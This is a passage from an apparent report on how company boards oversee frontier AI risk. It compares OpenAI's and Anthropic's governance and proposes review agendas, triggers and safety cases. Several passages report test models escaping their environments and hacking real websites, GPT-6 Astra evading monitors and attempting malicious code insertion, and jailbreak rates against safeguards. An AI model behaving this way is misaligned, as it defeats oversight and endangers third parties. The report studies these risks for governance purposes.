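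Anthropic's experts assess the risks and draft the report. Colleagues then look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. The draft and the comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for plans to develop or deploy models.

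After approving the report, they must promptly send it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic that elects some of its directors. They also send their decisions and the internal comments. Including the comments is valuable because, if an employee had pointed out that Heron's 3 in 1,000 could be 30, the directors would receive that objection along with the approved figure.

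Directors can also use the report to compare what management promised with what it did. In each report, Anthropic must discuss notable departures from the safeguards in the previous one and any failure to meet the goals in its published safety plan. It must also review whether certain decisions, made between reports, to start using a model internally still seem reasonable. It must explain whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks, and why.

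Scheduled reports can miss individual releases, however. The policy lets a report describe the company's position on a date up to 30 days before publication. If Anthropic released Heron the day after that date and published its next report six months after the current one, about seven months could pass before a Risk Report had to cover Heron. To fill this gap, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. For a model in internal use that poses significantly greater risks, Anthropic must publish the analysis within 30 days of recognising this. But the rule about informing the board and the LTBT applies to Risk Reports, and the policy has no equivalent rule for these separate analyses.

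Anthropic's staff can anonymously report possible breaches of the policy, and the board receives an update on those reports every quarter, whether or not an investigation has confirmed them. If a breach is confirmed and involves a material safety risk, the company must notify the board promptly. At least one director must receive any report that concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer. These rules resemble SB 53's requirement to share employees' warnings of danger with directors every quarter, but they also cover breaches of Anthropic's own policy.

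The LTBT's role has grown. Version 3.2 of the policy formally required regular briefings for the trustees and let them ask for an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers (Anthropic, 2026). The board now has a smaller role in technical choices, and directors see the results of tests they had no say in choosing. In October 2024, Anthropic moved away from having the board approve evaluations in advance, because its most accurate tests changed too often for that to be practical.

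### When Anthropic's directors must approve

Anthropic's executives need explicit approval from both the board and the LTBT when "marginal risk analysis" plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. Marginal risk analysis is the argument that a company's models add little danger because other companies' models are already dangerous. If Anthropic defended releasing Heron by arguing that 3 successful attempts in 1,000 is acceptable in itself, the two executives could approve the report on their own. The directors and trustees would also have to agree if Anthropic argued that criminals could get the same help from a competitor's model with weaker safeguards.

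This argument is part of the reason Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. The company feared that if only careful developers paused, the least careful would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. On that view, refusing to release Heron could leave the world no safer. But every developer can make the same argument about the others. Five companies could each release a dangerous model, correctly arguing that four others already had one, and the barriers to misuse would be lower than if all five had waited.

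Executives under commercial pressure are poor judges of when the argument is sound, so it makes sense to involve people further from the competition. When Anthropic considers the industry's overall risk high and relies partly on this argument, its report must also compare competitors' safeguards with its own and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. This gives directors more evidence in the cases where they have to decide.

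The policy doesn't name anyone to judge whether the comparison with competitors played a "major" role, and the executives who need approval also control how the case for release is written. They could attribute a decision to Heron's low absolute risk when competitors' behaviour was the deciding factor. The internal comments might reveal this, but the directors would read them after the decision.

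### Four differences between the designs

| | OpenAI's SSC | Anthropic's board | Anthropic's LTBT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before or after the decision | Can stop a release or require more safeguards beforehand | Told after executives approve a Risk Report; must approve first if comparison with competitors plays a major role | Same as the board |
| What starts a review | Major releases, plus regular reports | Risk Report every three to six months; quarterly updates on possible breaches | Risk Report every three to six months; regular briefings |
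| Who sits on it | Directors of the foundation, with a chair who is not on the company's board | The company's directors, some of whom the LTBT elects | Trustees without a financial stake |
| What the public sees | Safety information about each major model; no regular account of the committee's decisions | Redacted Risk Report with management's reasons; no required account of the directors' response | Same as for the board |

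OpenAI's design suits decisions that are hard to reverse. A director who objects to Heron before its release is asking for a delay, but after release the same objection would require the company to withdraw a product that customers may have built their own services on. Withdrawing Heron will also not help if someone has already used it to plan an attack.

The argument for telling directors afterwards is that it keeps executives responsible. If two named executives make a bad decision, they can't defend it by saying that the board approved it, which is a tempting defence when the board relied on the executives' own papers. Directors who did not approve a decision may also find it easier to criticise, a version of Kirwan and colleagues' argument that distance helps outsiders hold managers to account. Telling directors afterwards works best for decisions that the company can still change, such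 as whether to keep a model in use or how much to spend on monitoring. For the release of a model with a new dangerous capability, OpenAI's approach seems safer, provided that the committee has time to read the evidence.

Release reviews have different weaknesses from calendar reviews. A release review gives directors the evidence while they can still act on it, but the launch date may already be set and the papers may arrive late. It can also miss dangers that arise earlier in development. The models that broke into Hugging Face were still being tested, so a committee that reviewed only launches would have had no occasion to discuss them. The SSC's remit does cover development, but Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about earlier escapes from OpenAI's test environments.

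Calendar reviews cover models in internal use and changes that build up slowly, and directors can read the report without holding up a launch. But the intervals can be too short. Anthropic originally carried out comprehensive evaluations every three months, then moved to every six in 2024 after finding that the shorter cycle pushed its teams to test often rather than thoroughly. Calendar reviews and examinations of single systems work well together, and each company already uses some of both. OpenAI's committee receives regular reports between launches, and Anthropic publishes extra analyses of significantly more capable models.

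OpenAI relies heavily on one member, Kolter. His technical knowledge, position outside the company's board and access to its meetings together come close to the banking supervisors' definition of effective challenge. The agreements require his successor to be independent of the company's board but not to have technical expertise. Anthropic gives the task of reviewing risk to both its whole board and a separate group of trustees. The trustees own no shares, so they have no investment to protect, and electing some of the directors gives them influence beyond the Risk Report. Having two bodies makes it less likely that one compliant group will let a bad decision through, but where executives only have to inform them, each may assume that the other is asking the hard questions.

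Anthropic's arrangements are also easier to change. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose amendments, and the board approves them after consulting the LTBT. The company put five versions of the policy into effect between late February and early July 2026. One gave the trustees new powers. Another guaranteed access to the full Risk Report to at least 200 employees, rather than to all staff with regular clearance. Anthropic published this change and said it needed to protect highly sensitive information as the company grows. Quick revisions by managers can keep the policy up to date with the technology, but directors then have to watch for changes to the rules as well as breaches of them.

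Anthropic publishes more than OpenAI does about why it accepts a risk. The public version of each Risk Report contains its reasoning on whether the benefits justify the danger, and the company must acknowledge each redaction. OpenAI publishes extensive test results when it releases a model. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra even reports that the model can sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers ask it to carry out sabotage. But the overview doesn't mention the SSC, so readers learn what management found but not whether the committee accepted it readily, demanded changes or was divided.

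Companies have good reasons to keep some of this private. Directors may speak less freely if they expect the press to report their doubts, and a detailed account of a weak safeguard could help an attacker. But a company could still publish how often its directors met on safety, whether they asked for changes and how many releases they delayed. OpenAI must publish a report on progress towards its mission at least once a year. It could include this information there, though the agreement does not require it. The public learned that the SSC had formally asked for two delays only because Kolter had to testify in court.

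## How is a quarterly review organised, and when is a quarter too long to wait?

OpenAI's committee works largely around major releases, and Anthropic's directors receive a Risk Report every three to six months. Most companies have no such cycle for AI and have to fit their reviews into a calendar built around financial reporting, with committees meeting about once a quarter. None of the laws described earlier gives directors a full agenda for those meetings. The agenda below draws on guidance for directors and on the failures that shareholders alleged at Blue Bell and Boeing.

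### Five items for every meeting

Directors can compare one quarter with the last only if managers report on the same things each time. Five items cover most of what directors need.

The review starts with the inventory, since managers can't report on a system they don't know the company has. Sandlin and colleagues suggest asking management for a map of the AI tools in use, the data each tool can reach and how the company governs it. The committee needs to see which systems the company has added or retired since the last meeting, how many nobody has assessed, and which manager is responsible for each important one, but it doesn't need to read all 300 entries.

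Changes to existing systems are easier to miss than new systems. Suppose the bank that bought Heron used to have a clerk check every reply Heron drafted, and now lets Heron send routine replies by itself. The model and its system card haven't changed, but a wrong answer now reaches the customer. Managers should therefore report new versions, new data and new permissions as well as new systems.

Managers then go through incidents and near misses. A near miss is a failure that was stopped before it did harm. Directors should ask whether a safeguard stopped it, such as a filter that caught a faulty loan summary, or whether the bank was lucky, such as when a clerk happened to remember the applicant. They should also question a quarter with no reported incidents, because staff may have nowhere to report them.

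The paper should give each overdue safeguard's original deadline next to the current one. Otherwise a manager who postpones a safeguard every quarter can keep presenting it as nearly finished. Directors also need to know what protects the system in the meantime.

The remaining item is how close each system has come to a threshold. Heron's users got 2.25 times as many laboratory steps right as the internet group, above the threshold of 2. If the developer's two previous models had scored 1.4 and 1.7, directors who saw those ratios side by side could have asked for stronger safeguards before Heron existed. The bank can track the error rate in its loan summaries the same way.

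### What the board settles once a year

Directors should set the limit on acceptable risk at a different meeting from the one where they judge a particular system, or they may set the limit to fit the result. The limit has to be specific enough for a system to fail it. The bank's board might decide that no AI system may refuse a loan unless a person reviews the decision, and that no more than 1 in 200 loan summaries may leave out a debt. The board of Heron's developer would need a similar limit on how many attacks may get past the safeguards.

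The framework also needs a yearly review. Directors should ask whether its thresholds still describe the right dangers and whether managers followed it. Anthropic commissions an outside review about once a year to check whether the company kept to the main procedures in its policy. The reviewers don't assess whether the company's decisions were good, so the directors still have to judge that themselves. Sandlin and colleagues also want the full board to monitor AI risk regularly, for example through a yearly report from management on all the company's risks.

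### Choosing a system for a deep dive

The standing agenda items should leave time for a detailed examination of one system each quarter, or perhaps two. The law firm Debevoise, in *AI and Board Oversight* (2025), suggests that boards ask for briefings on AI projects that could significantly affect revenue, important risk or compliance controls, or large numbers of customers. These criteria are a good test of how much a system matters to the business, but they reveal little about how well anyone understands it, and a small trial with no revenue could meet none of them and still be dangerous.

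A fuller test uses five criteria: the harm the system could do, how heavily the company relies on it, how new it is, how much it has changed recently, and how weak the evidence about it is. The table scores five hypothetical systems at the bank on each criterion, from 0 (low) to 3 (high).

| System | Possible harm | Reliance | Novelty | Recent change | Weak evidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
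| Coding agent that changes payment software | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 12 |
| Heron, summarising loan applications | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 11 |
| Note-taker for internal meetings | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| Fraud filter that blocks payments | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Statistical model that predicts repayment | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 7 |

The coding agent should go first. One bad change could stop payments for every customer, and so far the bank has little more than the supplier's demonstration to go on. This is also a good time to examine the agent, because the bank hardly relies on it yet and could still refuse it with little disruption. Heron should go second because its supplier replaced the model last month, and the bank ran its tests on old loan files with the previous version.

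The totals then wrongly rank the note-taker above the fraud filter and the repayment model, although the worst the note-taker can do is garble or leak the record of a meeting. It is better to use possible harm to decide which systems qualify, and the other four criteria to rank them. If a system must score at least 2 for harm to qualify, the note-taker drops out and managers can deal with it.

The repayment model still comes last, yet it influences more loans than anything else on the list, and an old model can slowly go wrong as borrowers change. The board could therefore require a deep dive every two years for any system with a 3 for harm, whatever its rank. Managers will usually propose the marks, so the committee's chair should be free to change them and to pick a system that managers did not suggest. With the five standing items at every meeting, the bank's year might look like this:

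| Meeting | Deep dive | Yearly item |
|---|---|---|
| February | Coding agent | How much risk is acceptable |
| May | Heron's loan summaries | The framework and its thresholds |
| August | Fraud filter | Outside check on whether managers followed the framework |
| November | Repayment model | Full risk report to the whole board |

A frontier developer can score its models in the same way. A model that its engineers already use but the public does not will often score high for novelty and for weak evidence, even though it brings in no revenue.

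### Who does the work, and what the minutes record

Most boards handle AI as a full board or divide it among their standing committees. Protiviti, a consulting firm, surveyed 772 directors and senior executives in late 2025 for *The Board's AI Moment* (2026). In that survey, 52% said the full board dealt with management on AI, 27% said each standing committee handled its own part, and 13% said a single committee did most of the work.

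Dividing AI oversight among committees lets the directors who know most about each question review it. NACD's *2025 Private Company Board Practices and Oversight Survey* (2025) suggests, for example, that the committee responsible for pay could oversee AI's effects on the workforce. But the audit committee might then review the security of the bank's coding agent while the pay committee reviews its effects on staffing, and nobody would judge the agent as a whole. One committee should therefore keep the inventory and choose which systems to examine in detail, even if other committees do some of the work.

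That committee can go through the standing items and the evidence in detail. The full board should keep the decisions that bind the whole company: setting the limit on risk, accepting a residual risk above it, and approving any release or use that would be hard to reverse. The committee's chair should report to the board personally and mention any disagreement within the committee. Managers have already selected information for the committee, and they would be selecting it again if they wrote the summary for the other directors.

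The minutes matter because courts have drawn conclusions from what minutes leave out, as happened to Boeing's directors. An entry such as "The committee discussed AI risk" shows little more than that the committee met. A useful entry records what directors read, what they questioned, what they decided and why, and who must do what by when. For the coding agent, the entry might read: "The committee received the test report a week before the meeting. A director asked why testers had tried only 40 attacks. The committee will let the agent propose changes to payment software but not install them, because 40 attacks are too few to rely on. The head of security will report on 200 more attacks by 30 April."

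A word-for-word record of the meeting would be worse than a summary, because directors may stop voicing doubts if they expect them to be read out in court. The minutes should still note any dissent and any condition under which the board would reconsider its decision.

### How often boards discuss AI in practice

Few boards review AI this regularly. In Protiviti's survey, 26% of respondents said AI was on the agenda at every board meeting. Another 32% said it came up mainly when the board set strategy, 19% only when managers raised it, 9% twice a year and 13% rarely. Protiviti acknowledges that some respondents may have left out committee meetings. In technology, media and telecommunications, 55% of companies discussed AI at every meeting, compared with 33% in financial services.

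Protiviti also reports that 63% of organisations with high returns from AI discuss it at every board meeting, compared with 13% of those with low returns. This doesn't show that discussion improves returns, because a board has more reason to talk about AI once the company is making money from it.

NACD's figures for 2023 and 2025 measure different things, so they don't show how much boards' attention to AI has grown. NACD (2023) reported that 28% of respondents said AI featured regularly in board conversations. In NACD's *2025 Public Company Board Practices Oversight Survey* (2025), 62% said their board had set aside agenda time for a full-board discussion of AI, which could include boards that did so only once. NACD (2026) has since surveyed boards on strategy, risk and human capital, but only members can read the results.

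Surveys that tracked one measure over time also found more boards discussing AI, though the increase was smaller or less consistent. *Governance of AI* (Marks, Abrash and Probst, 2025) reports that the share of respondents who said AI was not on the board's agenda fell from 45% to 31% between two global surveys by the accounting firm Deloitte. In a US survey, Deloitte (2025) found that the share of companies where AI had never been on a board or committee agenda had fallen by 35 percentage points since 2023, while the share that discussed it only as needed, rather than on a schedule, had risen by 22 points. Among the largest companies, 70% discussed it as needed, 7% quarterly and none at every regular board meeting. Only 56 people answered, so the exact percentages mean little, but they are consistent with Protiviti's larger survey.

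The content of these discussions may be a bigger weakness than their frequency. NACD reports that only 27% of the public-company boards in the 2025 survey had written AI into a committee's charter, and 6% had set measures for management's reports. Without fixed measures, managers can choose different figures each quarter, which makes it hard for directors to see a trend.

### How far AI moves between two meetings

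Even a board that meets every quarter may fall behind AI progress, which METR measures by a model's time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, in the time a human expert would need, that a model is expected to complete with a given reliability, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, March 2025) put the time horizon's doubling time at about seven months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, November 2026) put it at about 3.6 months.

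If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows by a factor of 2^(3/3.6), or about 1.8, in three months. If frontier models could handle ten-hour tasks at one quarterly meeting, they would be able to handle 18-hour tasks at the next and 32-hour tasks at the one after.

| Time between meetings | Growth if the horizon doubles every 7 months | Growth if it doubles every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
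| 6 months | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 12 months | 3.3 times | 10 times |

At the current pace, there is as much growth in a quarter as there was in six months at the older pace. To keep growth between meetings at the old quarterly level, a board would have to meet about every seven weeks.

The doubling time seems fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, which would mean the horizons grow by a factor of about 1.7 to 1.9 each quarter. The horizons were much less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Directors should therefore trust the trend more than any single figure in hours.

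However, the same proportional increase in task length can reflect different gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

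The trend also comes largely from software tasks whose results a computer can check. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolations were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam had to convert scores on a general index of AI ability into task lengths, which may account for part of the gap. Still, a board should not assume that messy work inside its own company will follow the same trend.

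A 1.8-fold increase in task length does not mean 1.8 times the risk. Suppose a cyberattack would take an expert 30 hours, and the trend holds for such attacks. If the best model's horizon rises from 20 hours to 36 between meetings, its chance of completing the attack rises from below 50% to above it, and a safeguard that was adequate in September may no longer be enough in December. For an attack that would take an expert six months, the same growth might change very little. Risk also depends on who can use the model, what they want and whether the safeguards hold.

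A single company's system also changes in steps rather than improving smoothly along the curve. The bank's version of Heron stays the same until the supplier replaces it, and then it may change a great deal in a single day. Directors who met every seven weeks could still hear of the change too late.

### Triggers for an extra meeting

Boards can shorten the wait without meeting more often by asking for written reports between meetings. Sandlin and colleagues suggest monthly reports, or in some cases one every two weeks. For anything that may need a decision, a board can agree in advance on triggers (events that bring a matter to directors before the next scheduled meeting).

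For example, Anthropic does an off-cycle analysis, rather than waiting for its next Risk Report, when it releases a significantly more capable model or finds that an internal model is significantly riskier.

A board that copied the rule would need to make two changes. For an internal model, the 30-day deadline runs from the company's own conclusion, so a company that is slow or reluctant to assess the model delays everything that follows. It would be safer to count the 30 days from a dated event, such as the end of a test. The rule also leads to a published analysis rather than a board meeting, so the board would have to specify who tells the directors and when they meet.

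Somebody has to own each trigger. Debevoise recommends one senior executive or committee answerable to the board for all core AI projects, partly because clear ownership speeds up escalation. Many companies have not got this far. The Conference Board's *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* (2026) quotes its researcher Andrew Jones as saying that many are still working out who owns oversight and how issues reach the board. A short list such as this one, with invented deadlines, would settle both points:

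| Trigger | Who must report it | Deadline | Until directors decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| A test result reaches a threshold, or comes within 10% of it | Head of testing | Tell the chair in 2 days; committee meets within 10 | No release or wider access |
| A serious incident, or a near miss that only luck stopped | Head of risk | Tell the chair the same day; committee meets within 3 | Restrict the system or switch it off |
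| A supplier replaces the model behind a high-harm system | Manager who uses the system | Tell the chair before the switch, or within 2 days if the supplier gave no notice | A person checks every output |
| An important safeguard is 30 days overdue | Manager responsible for the safeguard | Tell the chair in 2 days; committee meets within 14 | No new users |

The people in the second column should be able to contact the chair without the chief executive's permission. Otherwise the chief executive, who may have the most to lose from a delay, could prevent the meeting from being called. The last column matters as much as the deadlines, because managers have little reason to hurry a meeting if the system keeps running as usual until then.

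A trigger can also be too sensitive. If it goes off every week, directors will stop treating it as urgent. The board could let the chair settle minor cases by telephone, provided the minutes record the reason. At the yearly review of the framework, the board can count how often each trigger went off and look for incidents that should have set one off but did not.

### Do extra meetings turn directors into managers?

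A board that meets too often may start running the company. Directors who see every faulty filter will be tempted to choose the replacement, and if they do, they would lose the distance from managers that Kirwan and colleagues value. Extra meetings also take up directors' limited time. If a committee added eight meetings a year, each taking two hours plus four hours of preparation, each member would work another 48 hours, equal to about a fifth of the 242 hours that public-company directors reported for all their board work.

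Directors become managers because of what they decide, more than how often they meet. An extra meeting can be limited to deciding whether a system should continue, continue with restrictions or stop. In the bank's case, directors would decide whether the coding agent keeps its access to payment software, and engineers would work on making it safer. Triggers also take up little of the board's time in a quiet year, whereas monthly meetings take the same time whether or not anything has happened.

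This reply holds only while triggers are rare. If serious ones occur every month, and the board has not set the thresholds too low, directors will be drawn into daily operations however carefully they limit the agenda. They would do better to ask whether the company is adding AI faster than its managers can make it safe and, if so, to slow the rollout until they can.

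## What does a board need to know to decide about one AI system?

In a deep dive, directors decide whether to release the system, delay it, restrict who uses it or what it can do, keep using it, or stop. The paper for the meeting should start with that choice and then present the evidence that could change it. Suppose the board of Heron's developer must choose between releasing the model to everyone and releasing it only to vetted laboratories. A finding that 30 attacks in 1,000 get past the safeguards, rather than 3, could settle the choice, while a chart showing that Heron writes better code than a competitor's model has no bearing on it.

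| Proposed decision | Evidence that could change it |
|---|---|
| Release | An attack that beats all the safeguards together, or a serious danger that nobody has tested for |
| Delay | Signs that the extra time would not finish a test or repair a safeguard |
| Restrict | Signs that the wrong people can still get in, or that the unrestricted part is dangerous too |
| Keep using | New incidents, rising error rates, or a change to the model since the last approval |
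| Stop | Harm to people who depend on the system, or a quick repair that would remove the danger |

Delaying a system's release needs as much justification as going ahead with it, even though delay feels cautious. A delay makes the system safer only if somebody uses the time, so the paper should list the planned work and how long it will take.

### The parts of a deep-dive paper

The board paper should open with the decision that managers want, the date by which they need it, and what will happen if the directors do nothing. It should also include the options that managers rejected. Directors who see a single proposal can only approve or refuse it, and refusing can look like a lack of confidence in the managers.

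The board also needs a step-by-step account of who could be harmed and how. For Heron, the account describes someone with basic scientific training who gets past the refusal training and the filter, learns how to make a weapon, obtains the materials and makes it. Directors can then see where a safeguard could interrupt this sequence. The account also reminds them of the people who could be harmed even though they will never use Heron and have no say in its release.

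The section on what the model can do must also cover how hard the testers tried to find out. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test of 60 multiple-choice questions on practical knowledge that someone making a biological weapon would need. OpenAI uses the experts' consensus score of 80% as a warning level. Astra scored 63%, but it refused to answer many questions. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%.

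The true figure lies between the two, and a board paper that gave only the 63% would have placed Astra on the wrong side of the threshold. Directors should therefore see the best performance the testers could get from the model, how long they spent, and whether they used a version trained not to refuse. OpenAI treats its own results as a lower bound on what a model can do.

Directors need to know who attacked a safeguard to test it, for how long, what the attackers knew about the defences and what counted as success. If the people who built a filter attack it for two days and fail, that is weak evidence that it works. It is much stronger evidence if outsiders fail after a month of attempts in which they could see why each one was blocked.

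The paper then compares the residual risk with the limit the board has already set. If the board of Heron's developer accepts at most 5 successful attacks in 1,000, a rate of 3 in 1,000 is within the limit, but a rate of 30 in 1,000 exceeds it. The paper should give both rates until somebody has shown which is right.

The paper should also cover past incidents, including failures of earlier versions and of similar systems at other companies, because a new model has little history of its own. It should include objections from staff as well. If the head of testing wanted another month, directors should read her reasons in her own words rather than a line saying that the team "discussed timing". If all twenty specialists cited in a paper agree about a new technology, a director might ask whom the managers left out.

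Managers should distinguish between what hasn't been tested yet and what nobody knows how to test, since delaying the release helps only with the first. They should also say what would make them reverse their recommendation. It's easier to agree on that before release than afterwards, when customers and revenue depend on the model.

### Safety cases

A paper can contain all these parts without showing directors how the evidence supports the recommendation. Engineers in several industries address this problem by writing a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, and makers of cars and medical technology have since adopted it, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). To write a safety case, engineers break one large claim into smaller ones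 until they can support each with evidence.

For Heron, the large claim might be that the model is safe enough to release to the public with its present safeguards. The smaller claims could look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer has found the main ways Heron could help to cause mass harm | Review by outside biologists | A plausible route missing from the list |
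| Refusal training stops 90% of attacks and the filter stops 97% | Red-team results | Better attackers getting lower figures |
| The two safeguards fail independently | A test of the filter on attacks that have already beaten the refusal training | The filter stopping far fewer than 97% of those attacks |
| The developer would notice a new trick and block it quickly | A practice exercise | Staff taking weeks to respond |

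Whether the residual risk is 3 or 30 in 1,000 depends on the claim about independence. A safety case must state and support that claim, whereas a table of scores would leave it unstated. The claim can be tested on the 100 attacks in every 1,000 that get past the refusal training. If it is right, the filter should stop about 97 of them. If the filter stops only 70, the residual risk is 30 in 1,000.

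A director who knows nothing about machine learning can follow that argument and ask whether anyone ran the test. This is the best reason to give boards a safety case. Few directors can tell whether a score of 56% on a virology test is alarming, but many have spent their careers finding weak points in other people's arguments.

AI developers have begun to use the method. Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to safety cases in their frameworks, and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, started a research programme on them in 2024. Anthropic's Risk Reports have a similar structure. A trial version, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), concluded that the risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that lead to catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible".

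In its August 2026 report, Anthropic bases its argument about misalignment (a model acting against what people intend) on a series of numbered claims. The first is that its models are unlikely to be good at doing harm unnoticed. Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Anthropic Risk Report*, on his blog thezvi, that Anthropic acknowledged many of its other claims would fail if this one did. A director with one hour for the report would do well to spend most of it on that first claim.

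Mowshowitz accepts several of the claims, but not that Anthropic has considered enough kinds of danger. The company lists eight ways a misaligned model could cause catastrophe and argues that each is unlikely. He objects that dealing with eight expected dangers shows little about an unexpected one. He also doubts that Anthropic would notice serious misbehaviour, because models in one of its evaluations had unintended internet access and hacked real websites three times before a review discovered it.

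Anthropic's own chain of claims supported a risk rating of very low, but the company rated the risk one step higher, as low. In a later system card, Anthropic attributed this to greater uncertainty after companies disclosed incidents in cybersecurity tests. The adjustment was sensible, and readers can see it only because the report separates the argument from the final rating.

Outsiders can also criticise such an argument precisely. METR judged in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion of very low risk from AI that automates research. This gives directors a reason to ask for better evidence before they rely on the conclusion, though it doesn't show that the risk was high.

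Feakins and colleagues favour safety cases but think AI developers use the name without much of the method. Developers tend to write the case once a model is finished, and argue that the model is safe because their tests found nothing wrong. In aviation, engineers make an engine safe through choices throughout its design, and testing is only one step. Boeing's directors had their best chance to ask about the 737 MAX's engines when they approved the plane's development, years before its first flight. A board that wants a safety case should therefore ask for a first version when it approves a model's training.

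Other critics doubt the whole approach. Feakins and colleagues report Greenblatt's argument that safety cases have bad effects on how people think, and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Bowen and colleagues fear that a developer could stop testing once it had one persuasive case. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case grows with the evidence and stays under revision until the system is retired. Safety cases don't always work this way, even in established industries, where safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for cases that merely rubber-stamp a decision.

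One possible remedy is to have someone write the argument against the safety case, known as a risk case. Feakins and colleagues object that the UK's Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases, not accompany them. A page from a named opponent still seems worth having for a board, because part-time directors often can't find the flaws in a safety case without help, as a specialist regulator can.

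### GPT-6 Astra as a board paper

The papers that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee received about GPT-6 Astra are not public. This report has rearranged the company's published material below into the order of a deep-dive paper. The committee may have seen more evidence than this, or less.

In early September 2026, OpenAI had to decide whether to release Astra and to whom. It chose to release the model to the public but give its most advanced cybersecurity abilities only to a small group of testers at first, and then to vetted defenders through an access programme called Daybreak Blue.

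Directors would also need to know what the earlier delays had achieved. OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on August 7, 2026, that it was pausing internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. On August 28, it restarted its large training run for future versions after setting new requirements for the run, but it continued to hold back some smaller experiments. Directors would still have to ask which safety work remained unfinished on September 3, the day of the release, and why it could wait.

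OpenAI prepared for the possibility that attackers could use Astra to cause harm, or that Astra could attack a system on its own while working on an innocent task. The company's worst scenarios would harm many people who had never used Astra. They include an attack that spreads by itself through widely used software, disruption of critical infrastructure, and a break-in to international financial systems that costs billions of dollars.

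The evidence that Astra had reached the Critical level came partly from long tests on real software. In one, experts asked it to break into a well-protected web browser and gave it the source code and standard tools, but no suggestions for how to do it. Astra had a working attack after 29 hours, though on a version that turned out to lack some protections. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. In its own tests, the security company Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Directors would not have to resolve this difference, because OpenAI had already acted on the more worrying result.

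The published comparisons with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, include these:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber jailbreak attempts that the model refused | 59% | 91.5% |
| Test runs in which the model attacked planted targets | 56% | None |
| Test runs in which the model tried to get around a warning or block at work | 64% | 19% |
| Serious misbehaviour flags in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 | 34 |
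| Irregular's hacking challenges solved, out of 226 | 34 | 86 |

Astra did better on every measure of conduct, but the last row affects how much those results should reassure directors. A model that misbehaves half as often can still do more harm if it is much better at breaking into computers.

A jailbreak is a prompt meant to get around a model's refusals. A score of 91.5% means that about one attempt in twelve still worked. OpenAI tested the model alone, without the filters that also protect the public version, and used prompts written to defeat earlier models. Directors would need the jailbreak success rate against all the safeguards together.

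Four outside companies attacked Astra with its safeguards on and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. OpenAI's own attackers, who could read Astra's reasoning and the safeguards' internal rules, found new jailbreaks, and the company added countermeasures. A director could ask how long those attackers needed, which would give a rough idea of how long a determined outsider might take.

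OpenAI designed the test with planted targets after its models broke into Hugging Face. Testers set extremely hard hacking exercises and left an easier, forbidden target nearby, which Astra never attacked. But the UK's AI Security Institute got a different result when it simulated exercises in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra took malicious actions such as trying to slip harmful code into outside software projects. With clearer instructions against using the internet, the number fell to 2 in 500. The institute could not tell to what extent Astra acted this way because it suspected it was in a simulation. Directors would still want to know how Astra behaves when a customer forgets to include clear instructions against using the internet.

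OpenAI also found that Astra's written reasoning gave monitors less information about misbehaviour than the previous model's did. It said it would not accept further decline beyond a limit, but did not specify the limit.

The case for release depends heavily on limiting who gets into the Daybreak Blue programme. When users ask for a working demonstration of an attack on a software flaw, Astra completes 2.4% of the requests under its standard settings and 92% under Daybreak Blue. Directors should therefore ask how OpenAI checks applicants and how quickly it would notice a stolen account.

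OpenAI acknowledged that the restriction would also prevent some legitimate work on finding and fixing flaws, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. An estimate of how much of this work the company was holding up would help directors judge whether the programme was growing too slowly or too fast.

On residual risk, OpenAI concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". Directors can't check that wording against a numerical limit, so they would have to ask what rate of successful attacks the company considered sufficient and whether it set that rate before seeing the results. They should also ask for the internal Safeguards Report that the Safety Advisory Group used for its recommendation. The report includes details that OpenAI withheld from the public because attackers could use them.

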